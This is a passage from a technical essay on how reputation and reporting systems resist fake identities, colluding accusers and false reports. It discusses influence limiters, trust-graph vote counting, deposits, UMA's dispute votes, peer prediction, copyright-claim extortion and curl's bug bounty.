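There are two obvious ways to reduce the dues. Charging for new identities raises F, which lets the operator trust newcomers more but excludes people who can't pay. Giving each person one identity that she cannot replace, as a personhood credential tries to do, stops whitewashing altogether. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a related response for online communities, in which users keep a pseudonym but cannot discard it so easily. A later section covers how a reporter might carry a reputation without revealing who she is.

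### The influence limiter

Ignoring newcomers completely wastes their information, and trusting them invites Sybil attacks. The influence limiter is an algorithm that gives each reporter a little influence at first and more as she proves useful. Its inventors, Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. It works like this:

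1. Every rater starts with a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the system must withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate.
2. When she rates an item, the system moves its prediction towards her rating only as far as her allowance permits.
3. If the user later rates the item too, the system measures how much her rating reduced or increased the prediction error.
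4. Her allowance grows by the reduction or shrinks by the increase.

The harm a rater does can therefore exceed the good she has already done by at most c/n, so n fake identities together can do at most c in net damage.

Resnick and Sami call a system *(n, c)-robust* if no attacker with at most n fake identities can cause more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. In 2007 they proved that the influence limiter can meet this standard, under mild technical assumptions about the attack, while discarding at most O(log(n/c)) of information from each genuine rater. They measure this loss as the extra prediction error that the limits cause over all the items the rater rates, and it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log(n/c).

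The logarithm appears because allowances can grow like compound interest. Suppose c is 1, each good rating raises a rater's allowance by a quarter, and she has full influence once it reaches 1. If the system must withstand 1,000 fake identities, she starts at 0.001 and needs 31 good ratings. If it must withstand a million, she needs 62. A thousandfold increase in the attack only doubles the number of good ratings she needs, but her first rating has almost no influence in either case.

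A better algorithm could not avoid this loss. *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that any (n, c)-robust algorithm must, in the worst case, discard Ω(log(n/c)) of information from each genuine rater (at least a fixed multiple of log(n/c)). The proof uses attackers who guess at random, and a simplified example shows why guessing is a problem. If 1,000 fake accounts each flip a coin on ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right by luck. With a million accounts and 20 questions, about one will get all 20 right. A perfect record of that length therefore can't prove that a rater knows anything, so the system has to discount it for honest raters too.

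A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake identities would have to discard everything that genuine raters contribute, which would make it useless. A reputation system therefore still needs to limit the number of fake identities, either by making identities hard to obtain or by requiring a credential.

The guarantee also protects accused people less well than it protects film ratings. It limits net damage over all items, so an attacker who correctly reports many spammers can then do a similar amount of harm to one innocent target. Resnick and Sami chose this deliberately. A fixed limit on each rater's effect on any single item would protect the individual target better, but it would discard more of the information good raters provide.

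The limiter also works only if the system later learns whether a report was true. A film recommender learns this when the user watches the film and rates it, but a mail server that blocks an innocent sender may never receive the harmless messages that would have exposed the false report, so the liar would keep their allowance. The limiter also measures only the immediate effect of a rating. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker could use one rating to mislead later predictions, and that this is easier in recommenders because they use well-known formulas.

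### Deployed systems and recent tests

CrowdSec, whose open-source software detects attacks on servers, uses track records to build a shared blocklist of IP addresses. In outline, it gives each reporting machine a trust rank that rises with a consistent history, and it lists an address once enough trusted and varied machines have reported it. A new installation therefore has to build a history before its reports carry much weight. CrowdSec also compares the reports with evidence from its own honeypots, which are decoy machines that ordinary users have no reason to contact.

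The ERC-8004 registry for AI agents has no such weights. Its designers left the scoring of reviewers to outside services, which did not yet exist according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. The study covers the registry on three blockchains up to May 2026. It flags reviewers as Sybil if the first money in their accounts traces back to a common source, which could also flag some honest reviewers.

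| Blockchain | Median cost of one rating | Reviewers flagged as Sybil | Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | $0.0042 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | $0.0027 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average with almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one reviewer can drag any score down. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help only a little, because 1,549 ratings of zero would still bring the agent's score down to 50 and would cost about $4.18 at Base's median price.

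There is only weak evidence that anyone has used the registry to attack an agent. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings lowered the scores of agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings by a median of 9.1 points. But the study found repeated templates and scores, which suggest that someone was generating reputations automatically.

Adding reviewer reputations now would be difficult. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback on each blockchain includes neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so an outside service can't easily tell which reviewers were right, or even which of them had used the agent. If the service instead judged reviewers by how well they agree with each other, as in the Dawid-Skene method, it could end up trusting the flagged reviewers, who are a majority on all three blockchains and wrote more than 90% of the feedback on two of them.

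IPEK weights reporters by how closely they agree with one another, and tests this under a direct attack. In its hardest simulations, the attackers conspire to give honest vehicles the lowest rating and one another the highest, so that the authority revokes innocent vehicles, which is close to a false threat designation. To resist the attack, the authority takes the median rating of each vehicle and calculates each reporter's average deviation from these medians. A reporter whose average deviation is 0.5 or more loses half of its remaining credibility in each round, while one with an average deviation of 0.1 keeps at least 80%. An honest witness who catches one liar deviates from the median for that vehicle only, while a conspirator deviates for many.

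When a quarter of the vehicles were hostile and lied about severe events, IPEK wrongly revoked 7.8% of honest vehicles. Without the credibility test, it revoked 43.1%, even with the revocation threshold adjusted for that version. Abasıkeleş-Turgut also ran the simple count from the start of this section, with each rating weighted by the reporter's trust. The table shows the average share of honest vehicles that each method revoked across the four attacks with false ratings.

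| Hostile vehicles | Honest vehicles revoked by IPEK | Honest vehicles revoked by the simple count |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or fewer | 3% | 15% |
| 21–28% | 12% | 33% |
| 29–32% | 19% | 36% |
| 33–36% | 53% | 51% |
| 37–40% | 73% | 66% |
| 41–44% | 94% | 74% |
| More than 44% | 99% | 86% |

When the share of attackers exceeds about a third, IPEK starts to work against honest vehicles. Attackers are then the majority of witnesses for many vehicles, so their ratings set the median and the credibility test penalizes the honest minority. The outcome depends on the share of attackers among the reporters of a given target, and an adversary who directs all his accounts at one person can hold a majority there with a tiny fraction of all reporters.

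The simulation gives each vehicle only one identity, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut excludes Sybil attacks. Even the result in the best row would be poor where danger is rare. If 1 target in 10,000 were dangerous and the 3% error rate carried over, the system would wrongly designate about 300 innocent targets for every dangerous one.

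## Limiting influence by who vouches for whom

An adversary can outnumber the honest reporters of a target by adding accounts, and he can link those accounts to one another so that they look like a circle of friends. However, he needs a real person's consent to link that person to one of his accounts. The survey *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) calls such a link an *attack edge*, and many defences rely on attack edges being scarce. If they are scarce, the operator can limit how many reports pass through them, regardless of how many accounts lie behind them.

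### How SumUp counts votes

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, which applies this idea to sites that rank news or videos by users' votes. The operator needs a record of who trusts whom, and chooses one trusted user as the *vote collector*.

The calculation has to start from a particular participant, because an attacker could copy the honest network exactly using fake accounts, and a rule that treated everyone alike would have to score the copy as highly as the original. Cheng and Friedman proved that no such symmetric rule can be Sybil-proof, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026).

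A vote counts only if SumUp finds a route of trust links from the collector to the voter. Each link has a *capacity*, and every vote uses up one unit of it on each link along its route. The largest number of votes that fit through the network at once is the *maximum flow*. If every link had a capacity of one, three attack edges could never deliver more than three votes. But a collector who trusts five people could then receive only five votes in all, so SumUp gives the links near the collector more capacity:

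1. The collector divides a stock of tickets evenly among the people it trusts.
2. Each of them keeps one ticket and divides the rest among people they trust who are one step further from the collector. This continues until the tickets run out.
3. A link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets that passed along it, except that the collector's own links don't get the extra one.
4. SumUp looks for a route to each voter in turn and counts the votes that fit.
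5. If it counts more than half as many votes as there were tickets, it doubles the tickets and starts again.

Suppose the collector has 20 tickets and trusts five people. Each gets four tickets, keeps one and passes the other three to three friends. The collector's links can carry four votes each, the links to the 15 friends can carry two, and every link further out can carry one. An attacker creates 1,000 accounts, and three honest people further out accept links to them. All 1,000 votes must pass through those three links, so SumUp counts at most three. If 12 honest users also vote and each has a route to the collector with spare capacity, the total is at most 15 instead of 1,012.

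The position of the links matters as well as their number. If the collector had trusted one fake account, that link would have carried four votes, enough for a designation in the earlier examples. With C tickets and n users, Tran and colleagues prove that the expected number of bogus votes per attack edge is 1 + O((C/n) log C), which stays close to one when there are few tickets compared with users. The proof assumes that the attack edges are placed at random and that the honest network has no poorly connected parts.

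The limit applies to each item separately, so an attacker with three links could cast three false votes on every item. When the collector marks a vote as bogus, SumUp reduces the capacity of every link on the vote's route, and it eventually removes links that keep carrying bogus votes. It penalises links rather than accounts because the attacker can easily replace a banned account. Correct votes earn no credit, so he can't build it up on easy cases, as he could with accuracy-based reputation.

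### Tests on YouTube, Flickr and Digg

Tran and colleagues added simulated attackers with 100 attack edges to the real social networks of YouTube (446,000 users) and Flickr (1.5 million). SumUp counted about one bogus vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of the honest users voted. It also counted more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted. SybilLimit, an earlier design that decides which accounts to admit, let through about 30 bogus votes per edge on the YouTube network.

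The result was much worse when one of the collector's four links led straight to the attacker. In the first round, 400 honest users voted and the attacker got 800 votes counted. After the collector marked the bogus votes, the attacker could cast only 97 in the next round, and after 12 rounds SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges. A news site can accept one bad ranking, but a person falsely designated as a threat in the first round may already have lost her account.

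The researchers also reran real votes from Digg, a news site, with its founder as the collector. For about 800 articles that had reached the front page, SumUp counted fewer than half the votes. The researchers inspected 30 of these articles and found no obvious attack in 15. Among articles with fewer than a fifth of their votes counted, they found no obvious attack in 10 of 30. Some of the articles without an obvious attack may still have been attacks, because Digg's attackers often promoted decent articles for paying customers. Others may have attracted voters whom nobody followed. Only 15% of Digg's accounts belonged to its well-connected core, and most of the rest had no followers, so SumUp had no route to them.

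### MeritRank and fading trust

Maximum flow can also give each account a reputation score, equal to the most that could flow to it from a trusted starting point. This is less safe than SumUp's method. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a parallel attack, in which an attacker links his account to many fakes and each fake gets the same score. An attacker with a score of three could give 1,000 fakes a score of three each. SumUp avoids this by making all the votes on an item share the same capacity.

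MeritRank follows random walks from the starting point and gives an account a higher score the more often they reach it. At each step a walk ends with probability α, so trust decreases along a chain. A person who vouches for more accounts divides the same influence among them. If α is 0.4, an endless chain of fakes can collect at most 1.5 times the score of the attacker at its head (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …). MeritRank also multiplies an account's score by 1 − β if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through one other account. If β is 0.5, the chain's total falls to 0.75 times the attacker's score.

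Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on the forum of MakerDAO, which runs a cryptocurrency, using almost three years of interactions among 2,057 participants. Both kinds of decay, the fading and the bottleneck penalty, reduced the attacker's gain, and they worked best together. The bottleneck penalty changed ordinary scores less than the fading did. Discounting old feedback, a common feature of reputation systems, increased the attacker's gain, because the attacker could add new fakes every week and benefit from the extra weight on recent ratings.

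### Anduin and payments as links

A payment can also serve as a link, and its price is known. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments to rate online services that AI agents buy from. The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Their data cover 66 million payments over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, between 162,882 buyers and 50,390 providers.

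To rate an unfamiliar provider, Anduin starts from the providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and follows those customers' payments to other providers. The amounts paid set the capacities of the links. An attacker can invent customers who pay his own service, since he gets that money back. But to connect them to the buyer, he must also have them pay providers the buyer already uses, and he loses that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that his service's rating cannot exceed the amount he spends this way, however many accounts he creates.

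The test compared Anduin with collaborative filtering, which here counts how many customers the known and unfamiliar providers share. It covered 813 buyers who later chose a new provider and had spent $41,331 in total. The table shows two of Anduin's three versions. The amplified version gives the buyer's links more capacity when several customers lead to the same provider.

| Rating method | Buyers whose next provider it ranked first | Cost of ranking first for all 813 buyers | Cost of ranking first for the largest buyer |
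|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Anduin, plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |

The amplified version was about as accurate as collaborative filtering and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Plain maximum flow ranked candidates poorly because the buyer's own spending caps every score, so candidates were tied in the rankings of 78% of buyers. The attacks were simulated, and the proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. The protection is also modest in a market where the median payment is one cent. An attacker could rank first for the largest buyer by spending only 2.3% of what that buyer had spent.

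Anduin rates services, not dangers. A provider with no score may be a fraud or just new. Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, note that systems that accept only positive ratings resist slander but can't tell a malicious participant from an unremarkable one. An operator could use payment links to weight a reporter's accusations, but Ramji and colleagues did not test this.

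### What vouching has to give up

SumUp relies on relationships that existed before anyone voted. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, asked what a system can achieve without such relationships. In their model, as in file sharing, members do work for one another and report it to a centre that can't check the reports. Each member then favours those with the best scores. *Transitive trust* means trusting someone because a trusted person vouches for them, as the mail servers designed by Sirivianos and colleagues do.

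Under strong transitive trust, a member who has done enough work can pass her standing on to any number of others. Seuken and Parkes prove that this lets an attacker do a fixed amount of work, vouch for an endless supply of fakes, and receive unlimited work in return. The theorem covers systems in which nobody gains by misreporting and neither names nor members without links affect anyone's score. The proof swaps the names of real newcomers and fakes. Because the system receives identical reports about both, it must help the fakes if it helps every real newcomer the attacker vouches for.

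Weak transitive trust requires only that a member can pass her standing to one other person. A system can then prevent unlimited gains by using up a member's power to vouch as others benefit from it, but an attacker can still gain something from a fake. To prevent that, Seuken and Parkes's design lowers the voucher's own score whenever the person she vouched for receives help, so an honest member does better by vouching for nobody. The theorems are about sharing work, but an operator who asks members to vouch for new reporters would probably face the same conflict.

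The cryptocurrency Ğ1 limits vouching because it pays its members a basic income and so needs to count each person once. A newcomer needs five members to vouch for her and must be within five links of 80% of the well-connected members. Each member can vouch for at most 100 people. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculated that these rules could in the worst case let attackers create about 20 billion fakes. In the network of 2,590 members in April 2020, a simple attack by five random members typically produced about 100 fakes, and a few groups could reach 1,500. A more efficient attack might produce more, although the calculation leaves out the waiting times that would slow it down. The system can't screen out the attackers in advance, because five attackers vouching for fakes look exactly like five honest members vouching for their friends.

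### Real people accept fake friends

Field data from Renren, then China's largest social network, contradict the assumption that attack edges are scarce. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 fake accounts that the company had banned. In a verified sample of 1,000, real users accepted 26% of friend requests from the fakes, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. At a 26% acceptance rate, an attacker would need to send about 15 requests to gain four links.

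The fakes didn't form a separate region either. Only 20% had a link to another fake. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among them and 9.8 million links to real users (about 155 per account). A limit of one vote per attack edge would hardly restrict a group like this, because each account has its own link to a real user.

Most of these accounts were used for advertising, and a Renren friendship required little trust. *SybilBelief* (2013) contrasts Renren with Tuenti, an invitation-only Spanish network where the assumption held and a link-based defence worked reasonably well. An operator might therefore count only links that reflect real trust. But *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) reports that networks of strong real-world ties are often not *fast-mixing*, meaning that a random walk can stay near its starting point for a long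 time. Requiring stronger links keeps out more fakes but leaves honest people in separate clusters, which weakens SumUp's guarantee.

An attacker who hijacks an account gains the links its real owner earned. SumUp protects against this mainly by keeping only about three incoming links per account, so the fakes behind one hijacked account can deliver about three votes. Two hijacked accounts could therefore be enough to reach a threshold of four.

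### Isolated witnesses and connected accusers

Viswanath and colleagues showed in 2010 that several of these defences, despite their different algorithms, all work by detecting local communities around a trusted user. They therefore can't distinguish a group of fakes from honest people who keep to themselves because of their language, religion or workplace. If 1,000 real residents of a remote town had only three links from the rest of the network, SumUp would count three of their reports, just as it counted three from the 1,000 fakes. (The later section on suspicious clusters deals with reports that arrive together.)

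A lone witness may have no connections. If she asks colleagues to vouch for her, they learn that she is about to report something. MeritRank's bottleneck penalty would also reduce her weight if her only connection were one friend. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) describes a pilot called TrustGraph that lets people without connections join by presenting evidence. The pilot involved 65 experts and its success was self-reported, so it is weak evidence of how the method would cope with determined liars.

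Links offer the least protection against a well-connected group. Suppose 50 employees agree to accuse a former colleague of fraud. All are real people with friends outside the group, so SumUp could count most of their reports, especially if the collector knows some of the employees. The former colleague's own friends make no difference unless they vote too, because SumUp's count depends only on who trusts the reporters. If the collector later learns that the accusation was false, it can penalise the links, but by then the reports have been counted, and the employees did not have to put anything at risk to make them.

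## Deposits that a false report forfeits

The 50 employees would have had more reason to hesitate if each had needed to put down a deposit with the report. In such a scheme, a judge, who may be the operator, a court or a group of voters, decides whether the report is true. The reporter gets her deposit back, sometimes with a reward, if the judge upholds the report, and loses it if the judge rejects the report. Honest witnesses therefore pay less than liars on average, provided the judge can tell them apart.

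### How large the bond must be

Let B be the bond, R the reward for a report that the judge upholds, and V the attacker's gain if the judge upholds his false accusation. The judge upholds an honest report with probability q_h and a false one with probability q_f. An attacker who cares only about money expects to gain q_f(V + R) and to lose (1 − q_f)B, so the bond deters him if

B > q_f(V + R) / (1 − q_f)

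An honest reporter who cares only about money expects to gain q_h R and to lose (1 − q_h)B, so she reports if

B < q_h R / (1 − q_h)

The bond must be more than the minimum that deters an attacker and less than the maximum an honest reporter would accept. In the table, V is $10,000. R is $500 and the judge upholds 10% of false reports unless a row lists different values.

| Situation | Floor | Ceiling | Does any bond work? |
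|---|---|---|---|
| Judge upholds 80% of honest reports | $1,167 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Judge upholds 60% of honest reports | $1,167 | $750 | No |
| 60%, with a reward of $1,000 | $1,222 | $1,500 | Yes |
| 60%, and a designation takes four reports | $333 | $750 | Yes |
| 80%, but the judge also upholds half of false reports | $10,500 | $2,000 | No |
| 80%, but the operator acts before the judge rules | $11,167 | $2,000 | No |

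No deposit works at 60%, because honest reporters stop reporting before the attacker does. This is a serious problem for threat designation because a true report of a threat or an assault with no other witness is often hard to prove.

A larger reward helps because the honest reporter is more likely to collect it. Requiring four reports helps because the attacker has to risk four bonds for the same $10,000, although a target with only one honest witness then escapes. (The $333 assumes that the judge upholds or rejects all four reports together.)

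The last row matters most for automated systems. If the operator suspends the target before judging the report, the attacker may get what he wanted even if the operator then rules against him. The floor then rises to (V + q_f R)/(1 − q_f), almost ten times as high.

A bond that deters an attacker costs honest reporters much less than a fee that would do the same. If 80% of an honest reporter's reports are upheld, a $1,167 bond costs her an average of $233 per report. A fee would have to be $1,050 to deter the same attacker, and she would pay it every time. But the operator rarely knows how much an attacker values the designation, and even a bond at the $2,000 ceiling deters only attackers who value it at less than $17,500.

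### Wealth and motives

The inequalities assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose a reporter has $1,500 in savings, and halving them would hurt her as much as doubling them would please her. She would refuse to deposit $1,167 at an 80% chance of success, even though she would gain $167 on average, because a wrong ruling would leave her with $333. A company that wants to silence a critic would hardly notice losing the same amount. A union or a newspaper could pay the deposit for her, but it would then have to know about the report.

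Many witnesses report because they want the harm to stop. If stopping the target is worth $500 to a reporter, her ceiling rises as much as it would with another $500 of reward, and the 60% case becomes workable again. An attacker's grudge has the same effect, because it adds to V.

Bonds penalize people who are sincerely wrong but do little to deter them. A reporter who believes she has a 95% chance of success would risk up to $9,500 for a $500 reward, even if her real chance is 10%.

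### UMA and the captured judge

The operator still has to determine which reports are false before it can decide which bonds to keep. The developer documentation of Sui, a blockchain, describes a bonded process of this kind and calls the choice of who rules on disputes and the size of the bond "load-bearing". The two are connected because an attacker who can influence the judge raises q_f. If the attacker can win 90% of the time, the floor in the example rises to $94,500.

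UMA is a service that settles factual questions for blockchain applications. Its largest public test is Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares in the outcome of an event and each winning share pays $1. According to Polymarket's documentation, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first dispute starts a new round of proposals, and a second leads to one or two days of debate followed by a vote by holders of UMA's tokens.

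As UMA describes the vote, token holders stake (lock up) their tokens and submit secret votes over 24 hours, then reveal them over the next 24. An answer needs 65% of the staked tokens to win. Stakers who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, lose some of their tokens to the majority.

Most proposals are never disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 Polymarket proposals, or about 1%. This means few cases need judging, but it doesn't show that the other 99% were right, because a dispute requires somebody to notice the error in time and risk $750. Under the same rules, an accused person could lose her case because she was asleep during the time allowed for a dispute.

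In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and that the market paid out on "yes" although the two countries had announced no agreement. Many users suspected that a large holder of UMA tokens had swung the vote. Polymarket admitted on its Discord server that the market had resolved too soon, but it denied a "market failure" and gave no refunds. A captured vote could explain the result, but so could voters who read the question loosely or followed what they took to be the majority.

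The bond was too small to prevent either. If a trader holds 100,000 shares that an honest ruling would make worthless, he gains $100,000 from a false ruling. A $750 bond deters him only if he thinks a false report has less than about a 0.7% chance of succeeding.

UMA relies instead on the value of the tokens. Voters need a week to withdraw their stake, and UMA argues that a corrupt ruling would make the price fall before then, so the attackers would lose money. Someone with $1 million in tokens would lose $100,000 if the price fell 10%, which would only cancel the trader's gain. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that such votes can fail when the outside profit exceeds the cost of an attack, and that each successful attack may make the next one cheaper by lowering the token price. It also found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled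 more than 65%, enough to decide any question.

Some of the voters also bet on the outcomes. Barron’s (2026) examined a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters had decided and found voters with active bets in 36 of them. All of those voters sided with their own bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which The Defiant summarised, found a voter with a financial stake in only about one dispute in five, so estimates of the problem depend heavily on the sample and on how the reporters matched wallets to traders. Voting with one's bet isn't proof of dishonesty, since people bet on what they believe. One prominent voter defended the practice by saying the only alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest", as quoted in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026).

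An operator could appoint an AI model as the judge. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five language models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, restricting them to information from before the vote. The best model agreed with UMA's ruling 89.58% of the time. This score measures agreement with the voters, not accuracy, so a model that matched every vote, including captured ones, would score 100%. Polymarket has also moved partway towards an ordinary gatekeeper, because its newer contracts can restrict who may propose an answer, according to Nechepurenko.

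### Peer prediction

UMA's voters earn money by agreeing with one another, since nobody else tells them the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published a more rigorous version of this idea in 2005, called *peer prediction*, which pays a reporter according to how well her report predicts what another reporter will say about the same target. A witness who has seen signs of danger has some reason to expect that others have too, so a well-designed payment makes honesty her best choice if the others are honest.

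In the first section's example, reporters accuse about 1% of the targets they meet. If every match paid $1, someone who never accused anyone would match a random peer, and be paid, 99% of the time. A simple remedy is to divide the dollar by how common the answer is. A matching accusation then pays $99.81 and matching silence pays $1.01. A witness who has seen signs of danger expects $1.04 if she accuses the target and $1.00 if she stays silent, while one who has seen nothing does very slightly better by staying silent.

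A witness earns an extra four cents for honesty, while two conspirators who accuse the same innocent target collect $99.81 each. Pairing reporters at random doesn't solve this, because a liar comes out ahead even with only one chance in 100,000 of meeting an accomplice. When danger is rarer, the system has to pay more for matching accusations, which increases the reward for collusion.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a refinement that subtracts how often two reporters agree about different targets from how often they agree about the same target. People who accuse everybody then earn nothing. But conspirators can arrange to accuse only people whose surnames begin with M, and the system can't distinguish their agreement from that of two honest witnesses who saw the same thing.

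Paying reporters when their reports agree also gives a lone witness a reason to keep quiet. If she knows nobody else saw what she saw, she should expect the other reporters to contradict her.

### False copyright notices

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes anyone who knowingly files a false copyright complaint about online material liable for the damage, but the sender puts down no deposit. The victim has to identify the sender, prove that he knew the complaint was false, and pay a lawyer, so few victims recover anything. If only one false complainant in a hundred had to pay, the damages would need to be about $117,000 to deter as well as a $1,167 bond that was certain to be forfeited.

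Malwarebytes' *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (2026) describes an extortion scheme that the BBC uncovered. Criminals file false complaints against an Instagram account until Meta suspends it, then demand money to withdraw the complaints. Meta doesn't check the complainant's identity before it acts. One victim, who ran a history account, received several complaints from the same email address, so the attacker didn't need a second identity. He paid $50 in cryptocurrency because he expected Meta to take weeks, and the scammers immediately targeted him again. Meta later restored the content removed from the accounts the BBC identified. In a separate court case, Meta acknowledged that 13 copyright strikes against one user were fraudulent.

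Because Meta suspends first and checks later, the higher floor applies. If the extortionist earns $50 per complaint and eventually loses 90% of the rulings, a bond of about $56 would make the scheme unprofitable. If only one victim in ten pays that $50, a $6 bond would be enough. Most genuine rights holders could easily afford either amount.

The same bond would not deter people who are paid to get content removed. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) reports that hired complainants charge up to $5,000 to remove news coverage from social media. YouTube took down the channel of Monitori, a news outlet in Georgia, after copyright claims against three videos, one of them about a politician's wife's luxury handbags. By the same calculation, a bond would have to exceed $5,500 to stop a $5,000 job, and few photographers could afford to lodge that much to protect a picture.

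Companies sometimes sue the largest operators. A lawsuit makes sense at that scale, though not over $50. Meta, for example, sued Idriss Qibaa, who allegedly extorted people by getting their Instagram accounts banned and unbanned. He claimed to make more than $600,000 a month, according to Court Watch's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*.

### curl's rewards without deposits

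curl is free software for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations, according to its founder, Stenberg, in *The pressure*. From April 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws in it, so here the target was the software itself. Reporters lodged no deposit and could collect a reward, which meant that a false report cost them only the time to write it.

The programme worked well for about five years. It uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid out just over $100,000, an average of about $1,150 per flaw. More than 15% of reports had once proved genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people began to submit flaws that AI models had invented. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI "slop". Each report occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour to three hours.

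A reporter with a 5% chance of an average reward expects about $57 per report. With V at zero, the inequality gives a minimum bond of about $60. A researcher who was right 15% of the time would have accepted a bond of up to about $200, so on paper a $100 bond should have worked. Stenberg considered a refundable fee and rejected it as "rather hostile" for an open project. He later added that taking payments from many countries would create work and disputes over refunds, and that a charge would keep out some people with real findings. Bans and lower reputation scores had little effect because reporters could open new accounts. LWN recounts that he also asked reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

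curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Submissions fell sharply over the next few weeks, though the project had moved to a different reporting site at the same time. By October, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, could write that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

The evidence that ending the rewards caused the improvement is weak. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools, and the maintainers of several other projects noticed the same improvement. Rewards don't fully explain the original flood of reports either, because other open-source projects that paid them, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise. Stenberg had also suspected that many people who sent false reports sincerely thought they were helping, and the prospect of losing a reward or a bond doesn't deter someone who expects to be right.

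The curl project now has too many accurate reports. In spring 2026 they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and the maintainers had to check every one. A deposit would not reduce this load, because most of these reporters would get their money back. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October reporters must file all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help judge them. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below that level. The change gives criminals slightly more time to exploit the flaws, which Stenberg called unfortunate but unavoidable.

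## Detecting reports that come from one source

Deposits make false reports more expensive, but a group with enough money can still file 50 matching complaints. The operator then has to estimate how many separate witnesses the complaints came from. It can rarely see one reporter copying another, so it looks for indirect signs, such as accounts that act at the same time, keep reporting the same targets or make the same mistakes.

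### How many witnesses fifty reports are worth

A common estimate of the effective number of reports is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of reports received and r is the average correlation between two reporters' errors once the truth about the target is fixed. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. Correlation raises that variance to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The formula gives the number of independent measurements whose average would be equally uncertain.

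| Reports received | Effective number at r = 0.1 | Effective number at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At r = 0.5, for example, a million reports count as no more than two independent ones.

The formula is a guide and not a full likelihood calculation, because reports with the same average correlation can have very different likelihood ratios. Take four reporters like those in the first section, who accuse 20% of dangerous targets and 1% of harmless ones, and suppose r is 1/6. The formula gives 2.7 effective reports. With a likelihood ratio of 20 for each, the probability of danger is about 23%. But the same correlation could arise in either of these ways:

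- One reporter always copies another, and the rest are independent. Three independent reports remain, so the probability is 44%.
- In one case out of six, all four repeat a single source. Otherwise they judge independently. The probability is then only 0.2%.

Four independent reporters would almost never accuse the same harmless target, so when four reports do accuse one, they nearly always share a source. This is why even an occasional shared source does so much damage. The operator therefore needs to know which reports depend on one another, and when.

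### Mass reporting against critics in Vietnam

The Vietnamese network that Meta removed in 2021 used real accounts as well as duplicates, and it also fabricated evidence. According to Meta's full report, quoted in a catalogue of influence techniques hosted by Hack Liberty, many of the operators kept fake accounts that posed as their targets, often changing the name and gender to resemble them, and then reported the targets' real accounts as fake. Impersonation was among their most common complaints.

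A moderator who looked into such a complaint could have found two accounts in the same person's name. The reporters controlled that evidence, so it didn't corroborate the complaint, even though it would have seemed to support it.

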